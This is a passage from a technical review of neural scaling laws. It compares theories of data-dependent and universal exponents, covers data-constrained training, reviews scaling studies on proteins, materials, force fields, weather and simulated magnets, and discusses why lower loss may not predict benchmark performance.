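The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a set of children's-level stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ because there are far too many possible contexts, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several types of network gave consistent values, which suggests that γ depends on the text rather than on the type of network.

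| Collection | γ (standard error) | β (standard error) | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 (0.003) | 0.88 (0.06) | 0.185 (0.013) |
| WikiText | 0.265 (0.016) | 0.94 (0.16) | 0.141 (0.025) |

On these figures, training on ten times as much text lets a TinyStories model use context from 3.7 times as far back and lowers its reducible loss by about 35 per cent. For WikiText, the loss reduction is about 28 per cent.

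The researchers then trained small language models on portions of each collection and measured how the loss fell. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions across all 8 points on the WikiText curve and up to 10 of the first 12 on the TinyStories curve. In a more demanding test, they rescaled the loss curves for different context lengths using only γ and β. The curves fell approximately onto a single line, as the theory predicts.

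These results are good, but the experiment was small. Its models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. The two predicted exponents also differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the formula than for a difference between the two collections' exponents.

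### The universality hypothesis

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the way current language models work fixes the exponents, and that the data affect only the coefficients and the irreducible loss. For a well-proportioned model that goes through its data once, they propose

L = E + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

where c_N and c_D are the coefficients.

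The data exponent comes from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model must score it far above the rest. Let z be the typical size of the scores. Once z is large, the reducible loss falls as 1/z, but the rate at which training increases z falls as 1/z². So z³ grows in proportion to training time, which means that z grows as the cube root of training time and the reducible loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. In a single pass through the data, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

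This derivation assumes very little about the data. The correct probabilities must be peaked, meaning that one or a few tokens are much more likely than the rest, and the model's scores must still be well short of their final size. When Liu and colleagues trained a small test network on flat probabilities, its loss fell almost exponentially instead of following a power law.

The size exponent combines two other effects. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, and the resulting interference is inversely proportional to width. Their layers also seem to average out each other's errors, which leaves an error inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each is proportional to N^(1/3), which gives a size exponent of 1/3 and a compute exponent of 1/6.

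Published measurements fit this quite well. The two estimates of the data exponent from Hoffmann's runs lie on either side of 1/3, and both size exponents are close to it. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four models from the open Pythia series, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37. The Farseer runs also fit. But all these models learned from broad collections of text. The agreement is evidence that the exponents hold across developers and training recipes, but only weak evidence that they would hold for protein sequences. Liu and Gore call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification.

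### Evidence that could decide between them

Even for ordinary text, the two views give different exponents, 0.14 to 0.19 under one and 0.33 under the other. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads probability fairly evenly across possible next tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the model concentrates probability on a few tokens, and the exponent rises to 1/3.

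Differences in fitting may explain part of the gap. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit can make an exponent look less than half its actual size. Cagnetta and colleagues include a final level of uncertainty in their theory but drop it when they rescale their curves.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on random walks around a network of 8,192 points, where each step was equally likely to lead to any neighbouring point. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the data did. Liu and Gore point out that this counts against theories that trace every scaling law to a power law in the data. But the results also challenge universality, because the size exponent was about 1.03 and the data exponent about 0.75, both far from 1/3. In another experiment, the researchers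 replaced real web text with text from simpler and simpler language models. The size exponent shifted steadily with the entropy of the text, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. A defender of universality could reply that such small models and artificial sequences don't meet the conditions of the hypothesis. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that a transformer will have the same exponents on any sequence.

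In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained decision-tree models and neural networks on eight datasets of tabular records, including flight delays and bank fraud, with up to about ten million rows. For all but one dataset, a single exponent shared by all the methods fit almost as well as a separate exponent for each. Better methods mostly shifted the curve. The benefit of more data depended on the dataset, and had largely run out by one million rows for a set of financial-market records. Here the data seem to determine the curve's slope, while the method determines its level. This doesn't refute Liu and Gore, because their mechanisms concern large transformers.

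A direct test would train the same transformer, with the same recipe, on several collections that have clearly different values of γ/(2β). The runs would have to continue well past the early stage, and the fit would have to include E. If the late exponents follow γ/(2β), the data determine them. If they all come out near 1/3 and only the coefficients differ, Liu and Gore are right. The refit of Hoffmann's runs already achieved the necessary precision. Including a scientific collection would make the result directly useful to forecasters. The exponents already measured in several sciences, covered in the next section, offer a partial answer.

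Until someone runs such a test, a forecast based only on a text law depends heavily on the choice of theory. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, forecasters should not apply the text exponent to scientific papers. They could instead estimate a data exponent for papers by counting correlations in the papers and training one good model on them. A compute forecast also requires the size exponent, which the theory does not supply. Combining WikiText's 0.141 with Hoffmann's size exponent gives a compute exponent of about 0.10, the pessimistic value in the previous section's table.

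If Liu and Gore are right, the forecaster can keep exponents of 1/3 for papers, and perhaps for other sequences that a transformer learns in the same way. Domains where the next item is hard to predict may fall outside the theory, because the correct probabilities are not peaked. Weather models that minimise squared error may also fall outside it, because the derivation of the data exponent relies on softmax and cross-entropy.

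### Coefficients and irreducible loss

Even if the exponents stayed the same when the data changed, we would still not know the level of the curve. Liu and Gore expect the coefficients to change with the data but cannot yet calculate by how much. In the previous section, doubling the starting loss raised the compute estimate about 90-fold. With a compute exponent of 1/6, it would still raise the estimate 64-fold. The coefficients also determine how to divide compute between model size and training tokens. In Liu and Gore's formula, the best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, so if c_D doubled and c_N stayed the same, the familiar 20 tokens per parameter would become 160.

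If the exponents were universal, measurement would be easier, because a forecaster would have to estimate only E, c_N and c_D instead of Hoffmann's five constants. Cagnetta and colleagues expect different network designs to share an exponent but have different coefficients, so a forecaster using their theory would also need training runs in the target domain.

All these theories tie a language model's irreducible loss to the entropy of its data. This entropy can be calculated for Barkeshli's random walks. At a point with 13 equally likely neighbours, even a perfect model has a loss of ln 13, or about 2.56 nats. Nobody can do this calculation for scientific papers or protein sequences. Like a language model with limited context, a model that predicts an experiment from incomplete measurements has a minimum loss that extra parameters cannot reduce. Better instruments could reduce it and, if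 Bahri's results with noisy images also hold for experiments, might change the scaling exponent too.

### When unique data run short

Hoffmann's formula comes from training runs that used each text only once, so its D measures both the amount of training and the amount of distinct text. These two amounts differ when a developer trains a model on a small archive many times.

*Practical Scaling Laws* shows that the formula then fails in several ways. The predicted loss rises without limit as data become scarce. For a model trained on a single token, Hoffmann's constants give a loss above 400 nats, although guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens gives only 10.4. The formula also cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones, because it always predicts that a larger model will do better on the same amount of data.

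The paper proposes a replacement:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

D is the number of unique examples, T is the number of examples seen, counting repeats, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first two terms of h penalise a small model and too little training, much as in Hoffmann's formula. The last term is a penalty for overfitting that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data. The predicted loss stays between E and L₀ however large h becomes. The fit must determine eight constants. The γ and β here are unrelated to Cagnetta's.

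The researchers tested this formula in four domains: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-100), simulated flow through a porous material (Darcy flow) and TinyStories. They held back either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data, fitted the formula to the remaining runs, and used it to predict the loss of those held back. The table gives the typical error in the logarithm of the loss, where 0.10 means the prediction was off by roughly 10 per cent.

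| Domain | Most compute: Hoffmann's form | Most compute: new form | Most unique data: Hoffmann's form | Most unique data: new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.331 | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.179 | 0.078 |
| Darcy flow | 0.322 | 0.169 | 0.385 | 0.171 |
| TinyStories | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.063 | 0.056 |

The new form was usually better, but not always. On the TinyStories runs with the most compute, an older formula that discounts repeated data did best, with an error of 0.079. On Darcy flow, the closest of the four to scientific work, the new form roughly halved the error but still left it at nearly 20 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent on Hoffmann's own runs. So a forecast can be poor even when the scaling data come from the right domain and the formula allows for repetition. The constants don't transfer either, and the paper advises refitting them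 for each setting.

Expensive data also change how developers should spend a training budget. The researchers illustrated this with made-up overfitting constants, raising the price of data relative to compute a thousandfold, from the level of web text to that of expert labels or simulations. At the same total budget, the best plan went from about 3 passes through 120 billion tokens to 1,250 passes through 0.86 billion tokens. The best model was about 20 times smaller, and its loss rose from 2.14 to 2.66.

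How much repetition hurts depends partly on the training recipe. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) generally got better fits from a rival formula by Lovelace and colleagues. That formula takes Hoffmann's and adds a penalty for each extra pass over the data. With 100 million unique tokens, it predicts that the best achievable loss will start to rise between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. Baron and colleagues traced this predicted rise partly to weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero. Earlier studies had kept it constant, although larger models and more passes need more of it.

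The new recipe adjusted the setting with scale and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The old recipe's lowest loss was 3.35 nats, at 10^19 FLOP. The new one reached 3.27 at the same compute and less than 3.20 at ten times as much. A forecaster who had taken the old recipe's curve as the limit of what a model can learn from 100 million tokens would have been too pessimistic.

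The theories of the exponent also lead to different predictions about repeating training data. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps limits language models more than the supply of text does, so developers could reuse data. Their argument applies only to collections that are already large and varied, which a small scientific archive may not be. Repetition should help less under Cagnetta's theory, because training on the same text again does not reveal correlations that the sample was too small to show.

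Developers can also supplement a small archive with data from a related source, but the added data may follow a different scaling curve. On several datasets, Rubachev and colleagues found that extra training rows made neural networks better at predicting similar rows but worse at predicting the target rows, which were later or otherwise different. The decline began at around a million rows and occurred when the researchers chose the models' settings using data that resembled the training set. When they used data that resembled the target rows instead, performance generally held steady or improved.

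## Scaling measured in proteins, materials, weather and molecules

Researchers have now trained families of models on protein sequences, crystals, molecules, simulated magnets and the weather record, and fitted power laws to many of the results. Some of the exponents are far smaller than those for text, and others far larger. Most of the curves bend within the range that the researchers tested.

### Training loss on protein sequences

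A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. These strings look more like text than any other scientific data does. A protein language model learns from large databases of them, usually by predicting hidden letters, and its loss is a cross-entropy like that of a text model. Developers expected scale to improve these models as it had improved text models. The largest 2020 model listed in *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 1.2 billion parameters, and the largest from 2023 has 100 billion.

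Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, applied Hoffmann's method to proteins. They trained models of 5 million to 650 million parameters on 6.5 billion to 20.8 billion amino acids from UniRef50, a database that keeps one representative of each group of similar proteins. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.27, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.71. With ten times the compute, a developer would therefore make the model 1.9 times as large and train it on 5.1 times as many amino acids. Under Hoffmann's rule for text, both would grow about 3.2-fold.

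They also fitted a formula from Kaplan and colleagues:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The size exponent, α_N, was 0.0063 and the data exponent, α_D, was 0.0074. Kaplan's size exponent for text was 0.076, about twelve times as large. At face value, doubling the size of a protein model lowers its loss by 0.4 per cent. All the models reached a loss of about 2.4 nats per amino acid, whereas guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids gives 3.0. Serrano and colleagues concluded that scaling laws for text do not transfer to proteins.

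Their evidence for this is weak. The amount of data varied only about threefold, too little to estimate a data exponent well. Kaplan's formula also has no term for irreducible loss, so if the entropy of protein sequences is close to 2.4 nats, the fit must describe a nearly flat curve with a tiny exponent, even if the reducible part of the loss shrinks at an ordinary rate. Another of their fits, based on models of up to 150 million parameters, gives an optimal size of 50.6 billion parameters for a budget of 10^17 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model that large would use up the budget after about 330,000 amino acids, or roughly 1,000 proteins.

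The flat curve could also hide real progress. Serrano's team trained a 35-million-parameter model for one hour on one GPU and measured a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.43. The reported perplexity of the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM is 10.81. The difference in loss is only 0.06 nats for nearly 3,000 times as many parameters, and the two results may not come from comparable test proteins. But if the entropy is only just below the larger model's loss of 2.38 nats, those 0.06 nats are most of the possible improvement over the small model.

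UniRef50's 64 million sequences are only part of the available protein data. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* used 939 million sequences. Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models for it with different combinations of size and data, according to Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training*. Scaling data for the training loss therefore exists for proteins, and a forecaster could fit a law with an irreducible loss to runs like these.

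### Fitness prediction and model size

Biologists often want a model to predict what a mutation will do, but seldom need one to fill in a missing amino acid. In a deep mutational scan, a laboratory makes many variants of a protein and measures each one's fitness, meaning how well it works. ProteinGym, a benchmark by Pascal Notin and colleagues, collects more than 200 such experiments. In its simplest test, researchers give a language model none of the measurements. They rank the variants by the probability the model assigns to each sequence, then compare this ranking with the measured one using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

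In a 2025 post, *Have we hit the scaling wall for protein language models?*, Notin answered yes. According to arogozhnikov's (2026) summary, fitness prediction levels off above about 1 billion parameters and gets worse above 5 billion, in more than one family of models. Very simple methods do better than billion-parameter models if they combine a protein's three-dimensional structure with an alignment of its evolutionary relatives. Evo and Evo 2 rank near the bottom, even though they learn from genetic sequences and so have much more information to draw on.

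Training loss does not worsen in the same way. Serrano and colleagues quote a perplexity of 10.98 for the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and xTrimoPGLM's is slightly better at 10.81. Models therefore seem to keep getting slightly better at predicting sequences at sizes where their fitness predictions get worse.

Small models can also predict fitness well despite having poor perplexity. Valence Labs describes a model that a Genentech group trained in 24 GPU hours. It predicted fitness about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model that used more than 15,000 times as many GPU hours. Its perplexity was 13.72, far worse than that of the large models, though again the test sets may differ.

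Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, traced the decline to the probabilities that models assign to sequences. Model size, the choice of training data and random factors can all move a sequence's predicted probability away from the protein's real fitness, because databases do not record fitness directly. A sequence may be common because it works well, but also because it has many living relatives or because biologists have studied its host closely. The 2024 preprint *Protein Language Models: Is Scaling Necessary?* likewise points out that the case for scale assumes the databases represent the fitness landscape accurately. A larger model can more thoroughly learn patterns that come from ancestry and sampling, which lowers its loss but does not necessarily improve its ranking of mutations.

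Lowering a model's loss on the specific protein being studied can still improve its predictions. *One Protein Is All You Need* (2024) presents a method for training an existing model for a few more steps on the single protein that a biologist wants to study. The method hides parts of the protein's sequence, adjusts the model to fill them in, and resets the model before the next protein. The researchers tested it on 18 proteins whose structures ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, had predicted with low confidence. The average TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect structure, rose from 0.465 to 0.505. Seven predictions improved significantly and two got moderately worse. The method also set new records for fitness prediction.

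This result shows that loss can be related to biological usefulness, but it does not support the original scaling argument. The extra training lowers the loss on one chosen sequence, whereas a scaling law describes the average loss over a whole database. A forecaster who extrapolated that average from models below 1 billion parameters would have wrongly expected the 15-billion-parameter models to predict fitness best.

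### Fitness prediction and the amount of data

In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) examined whether adding training sequences, rather than making models larger, would help. They tested 14 AMPLIFY models, each with about 120 million parameters, on 213 ProteinGym experiments. AMPLIFY's developers had trained the models in the same way on yearly versions of the UniRef100 database from 2011 to 2024.

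The scores rose and fell from year to year, and the best average correlation was 0.38. Between 2018 and 2021 performance dropped consistently, even though the database grew by about a billion sequences. No power law fits these scores. Spinner and colleagues inferred that the models had not reached saturation, because they were still sensitive to which sequences each version contained. This doesn't follow, because scores would also move up and down around a constant level if extra data had stopped helping and only noise remained. The developers trained each model once, so the random factors that Hou and colleagues describe could account for some of the movement.

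Predictions for proteins with many known relatives tended to improve with the later databases, while those for proteins with few relatives showed weak or declining trends. The clearest improvement was for β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin, where the correlation rose from about 0.25 with the earliest models to over 0.6 with later ones. New sequences have also become increasingly similar to those already in the database, so the number of sequences overstates how much new information a model receives.

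Laboratory measurements helped far more than extra sequences. Fitting a simple regression to a tenth of each protein's measurements raised the average correlation to 0.52, and using 80 per cent raised it to about 0.675. These figures are somewhat inflated because mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and the test data. For β-lactamase, a regression trained on one earlier experiment had a correlation of about 0.6 with later ones, which the models without measurements matched only around 2020. But the experiments covered nearly the same mutations, so the regression mainly had to reproduce earlier results.

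### Broken power laws in materials

Materials scientists can calculate many properties of a crystal from quantum mechanics, without making it. This gives them training data with almost no measurement noise, but each calculation takes a lot of computing time. Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, calculated the dielectric function, which describes how a material responds to light, for 201,361 metallic compounds. This took about 2.3 million processor hours, or roughly 11 per compound. They then trained graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points with links between neighbours, to predict the dielectric function from the crystal structure alone. The loss was the average absolute error.

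They trained models of about 10 million parameters on seven subsets, from 2,500 to 160,000 compounds. After comparing four possible formulas with a criterion that penalises extra constants, they chose a broken power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α₂ × (1 + D_c/D)^(α₁ − α₂)

The loss falls with exponent α₁ when D is much smaller than the crossover point, D_c, and with exponent α₂ when D is much larger. For three versions of the network, α₁ was between 0.15 and 0.18, α₂ was between 0.38 and 0.42, and D_c was between 27,000 and 52,000 compounds (10^4.43 to 10^4.72). Halving the loss takes about 100 times as much data with an exponent of 0.15, but only about five times as much with an exponent of 0.42.

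Großmann and colleagues suggest that the network learns only broad trends from a small dataset, and that a larger one covers enough structures to determine the finer details of each spectrum. The break also depends on model size. The smallest networks stopped improving at around 40,000 compounds, those with about 1 million parameters followed a single power law, and only larger ones showed the break. With the data held at 20,000 compounds, the loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.41 to 0.58, until it levelled off at about 5 million parameters.

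The steepening appeared in all three versions, so it is probably real, but the value of the second exponent is much less certain. The fit determines three constants from seven points, only two or three of which are above the crossover. The data do not show how far the steeper part continues.

### Symmetry and force fields

A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, so chemists can simulate molecules without repeating the quantum calculation at every step. If the whole molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A designer can build this symmetry into the network or let the network learn it from examples.

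Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that design choices like this change the slope of a scaling curve a great deal, although it was common to assume that they only shift the curve up or down. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures in a single pass through the data. The compute exponent was 0.14 for a network with no built-in symmetry, 0.17 for EGNN, which handles directions as simple vectors, 0.26 for GemNet-OC, which works with distances and angles among up to four atoms, and 0.40 for eSEN, which uses more detailed geometric features. Using still more detailed features in eSEN made the curve steeper again. Halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute with the network that has no built-in symmetry and less than 6 times as much with eSEN.

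Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried to teach the first network the symmetry by adding a penalty to its loss for inconsistent answers on rotated copies of a molecule. With five copies of each example, training took six times as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change. In another test, they made 100 passes through 1 per cent of the data. The network without symmetry departed from its power law late in training as it began to overfit, but it stayed on the power law when they also trained it on transformed copies of the examples.

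*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (Trikha, Chu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast for crystals. It compared EquiformerV2, which has the symmetry built in, with an ordinary transformer on part of OMat24, a public collection of 118 million calculated structures. The data exponents were 0.242 for EquiformerV2 and 0.052 for the transformer, and the size exponents were 0.383 and 0.120. But most of the transformers got stuck at a loss of about 40, which a model can reach by predicting zero for every force. The transformer's fitted curve gives a loss of 42 at 100,000 crystals, so its exponent of 0.052 mostly describes a model that has barely begun to learn. No transformer did clearly better below 10^15 FLOP, and the best reached a loss of about 25, compared with 3 for EquiformerV2.

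Researchers still dispute whether built-in symmetry keeps its advantage at much larger scales. As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge, a 2025 study by Brehmer and colleagues found that networks without it can catch up if they have enough compute and their training data includes transformed copies of the examples. That study also reported a larger size exponent for such networks, the opposite of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result, although the tasks differed. Trikha and colleagues note that the best force field at the time of their study, EScAIP, did not strictly enforce rotational symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained only models small enough for a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory.

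For forecasting, the size of the effect matters more than which side of this argument is right. The Direct Approach example in an earlier section required a 28-fold reduction in reducible loss. That takes about 16 billion times as much compute at an exponent of 0.14, and about 4,000 times as much at 0.40. Both exponents come from the same molecules and the same loss, so even a scaling law measured in the right domain can misestimate the compute needed by a factor of millions if developers later switch to a better-suited network.

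### Weather at longer horizons

In weather forecasting, the scaling exponent depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Kiefer and colleagues tested their six-hour forecasting models on weather from 2018 to 2022. They measured the root-mean-square error pooled over all the atmospheric variables, and fitted a separate power law at every lead time up to 240 hours, using the best model for each compute budget.

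At a lead time of six hours, the errors lay almost exactly on a power law. The fit worsened at longer lead times, was poorest at 190 to 200 hours, and then partly recovered. The exponent mostly drifted towards zero and was much closer to zero at 240 hours than at six. Extra compute therefore improves a ten-day forecast much less than the six-hour law implies. The partial recovery near 240 hours shows why a forecaster should not judge a law by its fit alone, since a power law can fit well even when extra compute hardly improves the model.

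Pooling the variables also hid some failures. For north–south wind near the ground, error no longer followed a power law in the amount of training data beyond about 180 hours, although the power law in model size fit better. The fits to compute also failed for some humidity, temperature and pressure-height variables. The pooled exponent is therefore unreliable for any one of these variables, even where the pooled fit looks excellent.

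### Simulated magnets

The largest exponents come from a problem in physics. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) trained networks to estimate three physical constants from the simulated magnetisation pattern those constants had produced in two twisted layers of chromium triiodide. They varied the training set from 224 to 114,688 examples and the main type of network from about 80,000 to 10 million parameters, and averaged over 20 training runs at each setting.

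The squared error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents of 1.4 to 2.3 for one constant, 0.8 to 1.8 for another and 1.2 to 1.8 for the third. At an exponent of 2, doubling the data cuts the squared error to a quarter. Larger networks generally had larger exponents. Steep curves are plausible because the simulations contain no measurement error and the network has to recover only three numbers.

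Beyond 28,672 examples, the errors for the first constant became so small that the computer's limited numerical precision made them unreliable. Progress slowed for the other two, but the study does not establish why. The clean power laws required careful tuning. When Čadež and Kim kept the learning rate fixed in large networks, the loss fluctuated instead of falling steadily.

### The exponents side by side

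The table gives the fitted exponents for the studies that reported them in a usable form. The first row has Hoffmann's values for text.

| Study and model | Error measured | Data exponent | Size exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, web text | cross-entropy above E | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Großmann and colleagues, metals | absolute error | 0.15–0.18, then 0.38–0.42 | 0.41–0.58, then flat | not reported |
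| Trikha and colleagues, EquiformerV2 | energy, force and stress | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Trikha and colleagues, transformer | energy, force and stress | 0.05 | 0.12 | no reliable fit |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, no symmetry | energy and force | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, EGNN | energy and force | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, GemNet-OC | energy and force | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
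| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, eSEN | energy and force | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Čadež and Kim, magnets | squared error | 0.8–2.3 | 0.2–1.0 | not reported |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Halving the typical error cuts the squared error to a quarter, so an exponent for squared error is twice the exponent for the error itself. On the scale of the metals study, the magnets' data exponents would be about 0.4 to 1.15. The exponents for text would also look even smaller on that scale, because cross-entropy behaves more like a squared error. For small mistakes in the probabilities, the KL-divergence grows as the square of the mistake.

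Hoffmann's exponents describe the loss above E, the irreducible loss, while the fits for crystals and molecules assume that the error can fall to zero. That is reasonable for calculated data, which a perfect model could reproduce exactly, but would not be for laboratory measurements. The studies also mean different things by "data", because some repeat examples during training. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used each example once in their main experiments, as Hoffmann did, whereas Trikha's team made up to 50 passes through the data and Großmann's made 500.

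Two of the studies are missing from the table for other reasons. Serrano's exponents for proteins come from a formula that leaves out irreducible loss, which is probably most of the total loss in that case. Kiefer and colleagues plot the weather exponents but don't list their values, which change with every lead time.

Even with these reservations, the differences are large. Excluding the magnets, the data exponents range from 0.05 to 0.75, with the text value roughly in the middle. A forecast using the text exponent would have been about right for the force field without symmetry, too pessimistic for eSEN and too optimistic for metals below the crossover. Scientific models in general do not share the same exponents, even if Liu and Gore are right that large language models do.

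### Would small runs have predicted larger ones?

A forecaster with scaling data from the right domain still has to extrapolate, and the metals study shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the team had stopped at 10,000 compounds and fitted an ordinary power law to its first three subsets. On the broken curve that it later fitted, the slope over that range is about 0.17. Extending this slope to 160,000 compounds gives a loss about 30 per cent too high. The same slope implies that it would take about 700,000 compounds to reach the loss actually achieved at 160,000.

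Before this study, the mistake would have been hard to avoid because the largest collections of calculated optical spectra, which covered semiconductors and insulators, had fewer than 30,000 entries. A scaling study based on them would have ended near or before the crossover.

The loss of the ordinary transformers in Trikha's study hardly changed below 10^15 FLOP, so a fit to those runs would have been even more misleading, predicting that scale makes no difference. In other cases, forecasts from small runs would have been too optimistic. EquiformerV2 improved quickly at first, but its returns began to diminish above 10^16 FLOP. Progress on two of the magnetic constants slowed after 28,672 examples, and above about 1 billion parameters, protein models stopped getting better at predicting fitness.

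Small runs can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. On Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fitted curves, GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN up to about 10^16 FLOP and a higher loss beyond that. The curves for their four networks were otherwise the most regular in these studies, and two ways of calculating the compute exponent gave similar values. Their experiment, which used single-pass training on a large, uniform set of molecular calculations, was also the closest of these to the conditions in which Hoffmann measured his law for text.

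The scaling curves do not all bend the same way, so a forecaster cannot correct for the bends by making every estimate more cautious. The bends also occur at different scales, with the crossover for metals at tens of thousands of examples and the plateau for protein fitness at a billion parameters.

### Tasks without a published series

For every task with scaling data, researchers could obtain training examples in bulk by running a simulation or downloading a public archive. Health records, which a later section covers, are also an archive of this kind. None of these studies varied the amount of new laboratory data over several orders of magnitude. The closest is Spinner's regression on measured mutations, which used from 10 to 90 per cent of experiments that other laboratories had already finished.

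Each task is also a single prediction with a known answer. There appears to be no published scaling series for choosing which experiment to run, working out why one failed, or carrying a research project from question to result. These are the activities that the Direct Approach was meant to forecast.

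## Why lower loss need not mean better performance on a task

Scaling laws predict loss, but a forecaster usually wants to know how well a model will do a particular job, and so must also work out how loss relates to performance. The Direct Approach did this with the formula for k-performance. Most other researchers try to predict the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. The protein models in the previous section show how predicting performance from loss can fail, since the largest ones got better at predicting sequences and worse at predicting fitness. There is much more evidence for language models, because thousands of them have been tested on the same benchmarks.

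### From loss to score

In the best case, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the score follows this formula:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here y is the score and x is the loss on validation text, which the model did not see in training. Researchers fit the constants a, b and c to small models, separately for each task. They call the relationship linear because a plot of y against exp(c × x) is a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models.

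If c is 1, and small models score 40 per cent at a loss of 3.0 and 50 per cent at 2.5, the formula predicts 56 per cent at 2.0. The gain shrinks from 10 points to 6 because exp(x) falls by 7.9 over the first half-nat reduction in loss and by only 4.8 over the second.

This method is attractive because models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tend to get similar scores once they reach the same loss. Some researchers instead use a logistic curve, whose S shape suits tests where weak models score near chance and strong ones approach a ceiling.

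### How often the formula works

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of many sizes on several text collections. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, followed the formula closely. The other 28 showed five different patterns:

- inverse: scores fell as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic: scores changed direction along the way
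- noisy: scores improved, but with a lot of scatter
- trendless: scores had no clear relationship with loss
- breakthrough: scores followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then climbing steeply

Breakthrough tasks are especially hard to forecast. A team that has trained only small models sees the flat part of the curve and can't tell when, or whether, performance will start to rise.

The tasks and text collections were all widely used, so the low success rate doesn't come from an odd selection. But the 39 per cent figure depends on the range of models in Gadre's study, so it is not a general probability that a task will scale predictably. Lourie and colleagues also give no numerical cut-off for a predictable task, so someone else might sort a few of the plots differently. Gadre and colleagues made their strongest claim about the average over many tasks, which is smoother than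 the individual results but little help in forecasting one scientific job.

The choice of validation text matters too. Researchers who compare models trained on different collections have to measure all the losses on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of mostly web text. They measured every model's loss once on text from C4 and once on computer code in 100 programming languages. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and CoQA tests whether it can answer questions about a passage in a conversation.

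| Test | With loss measured on C4 | With loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | both sets of models follow the same curve | C4 models appear much better for their loss |
| CoQA | RedPajama models appear better for their loss | C4 models appear better for their loss |

A likely explanation is that RedPajama includes computer code, while C4 contains very little. Training on RedPajama would then lower a model's loss on code without making it better at HellaSwag. A forecaster for chemistry or medicine must also choose which validation text to use, and nobody has a rule for choosing it.

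Trends can also change between studies of the same task. Ten of the tasks in Gadre's study were also used to test DataDecide, a set of models that Ian Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025. Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and compared the results with Gadre's. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in DataDecide but changed direction in Gadre's study, which offered fewer answer choices. On MMLU, scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed greatly in shape and scatter.

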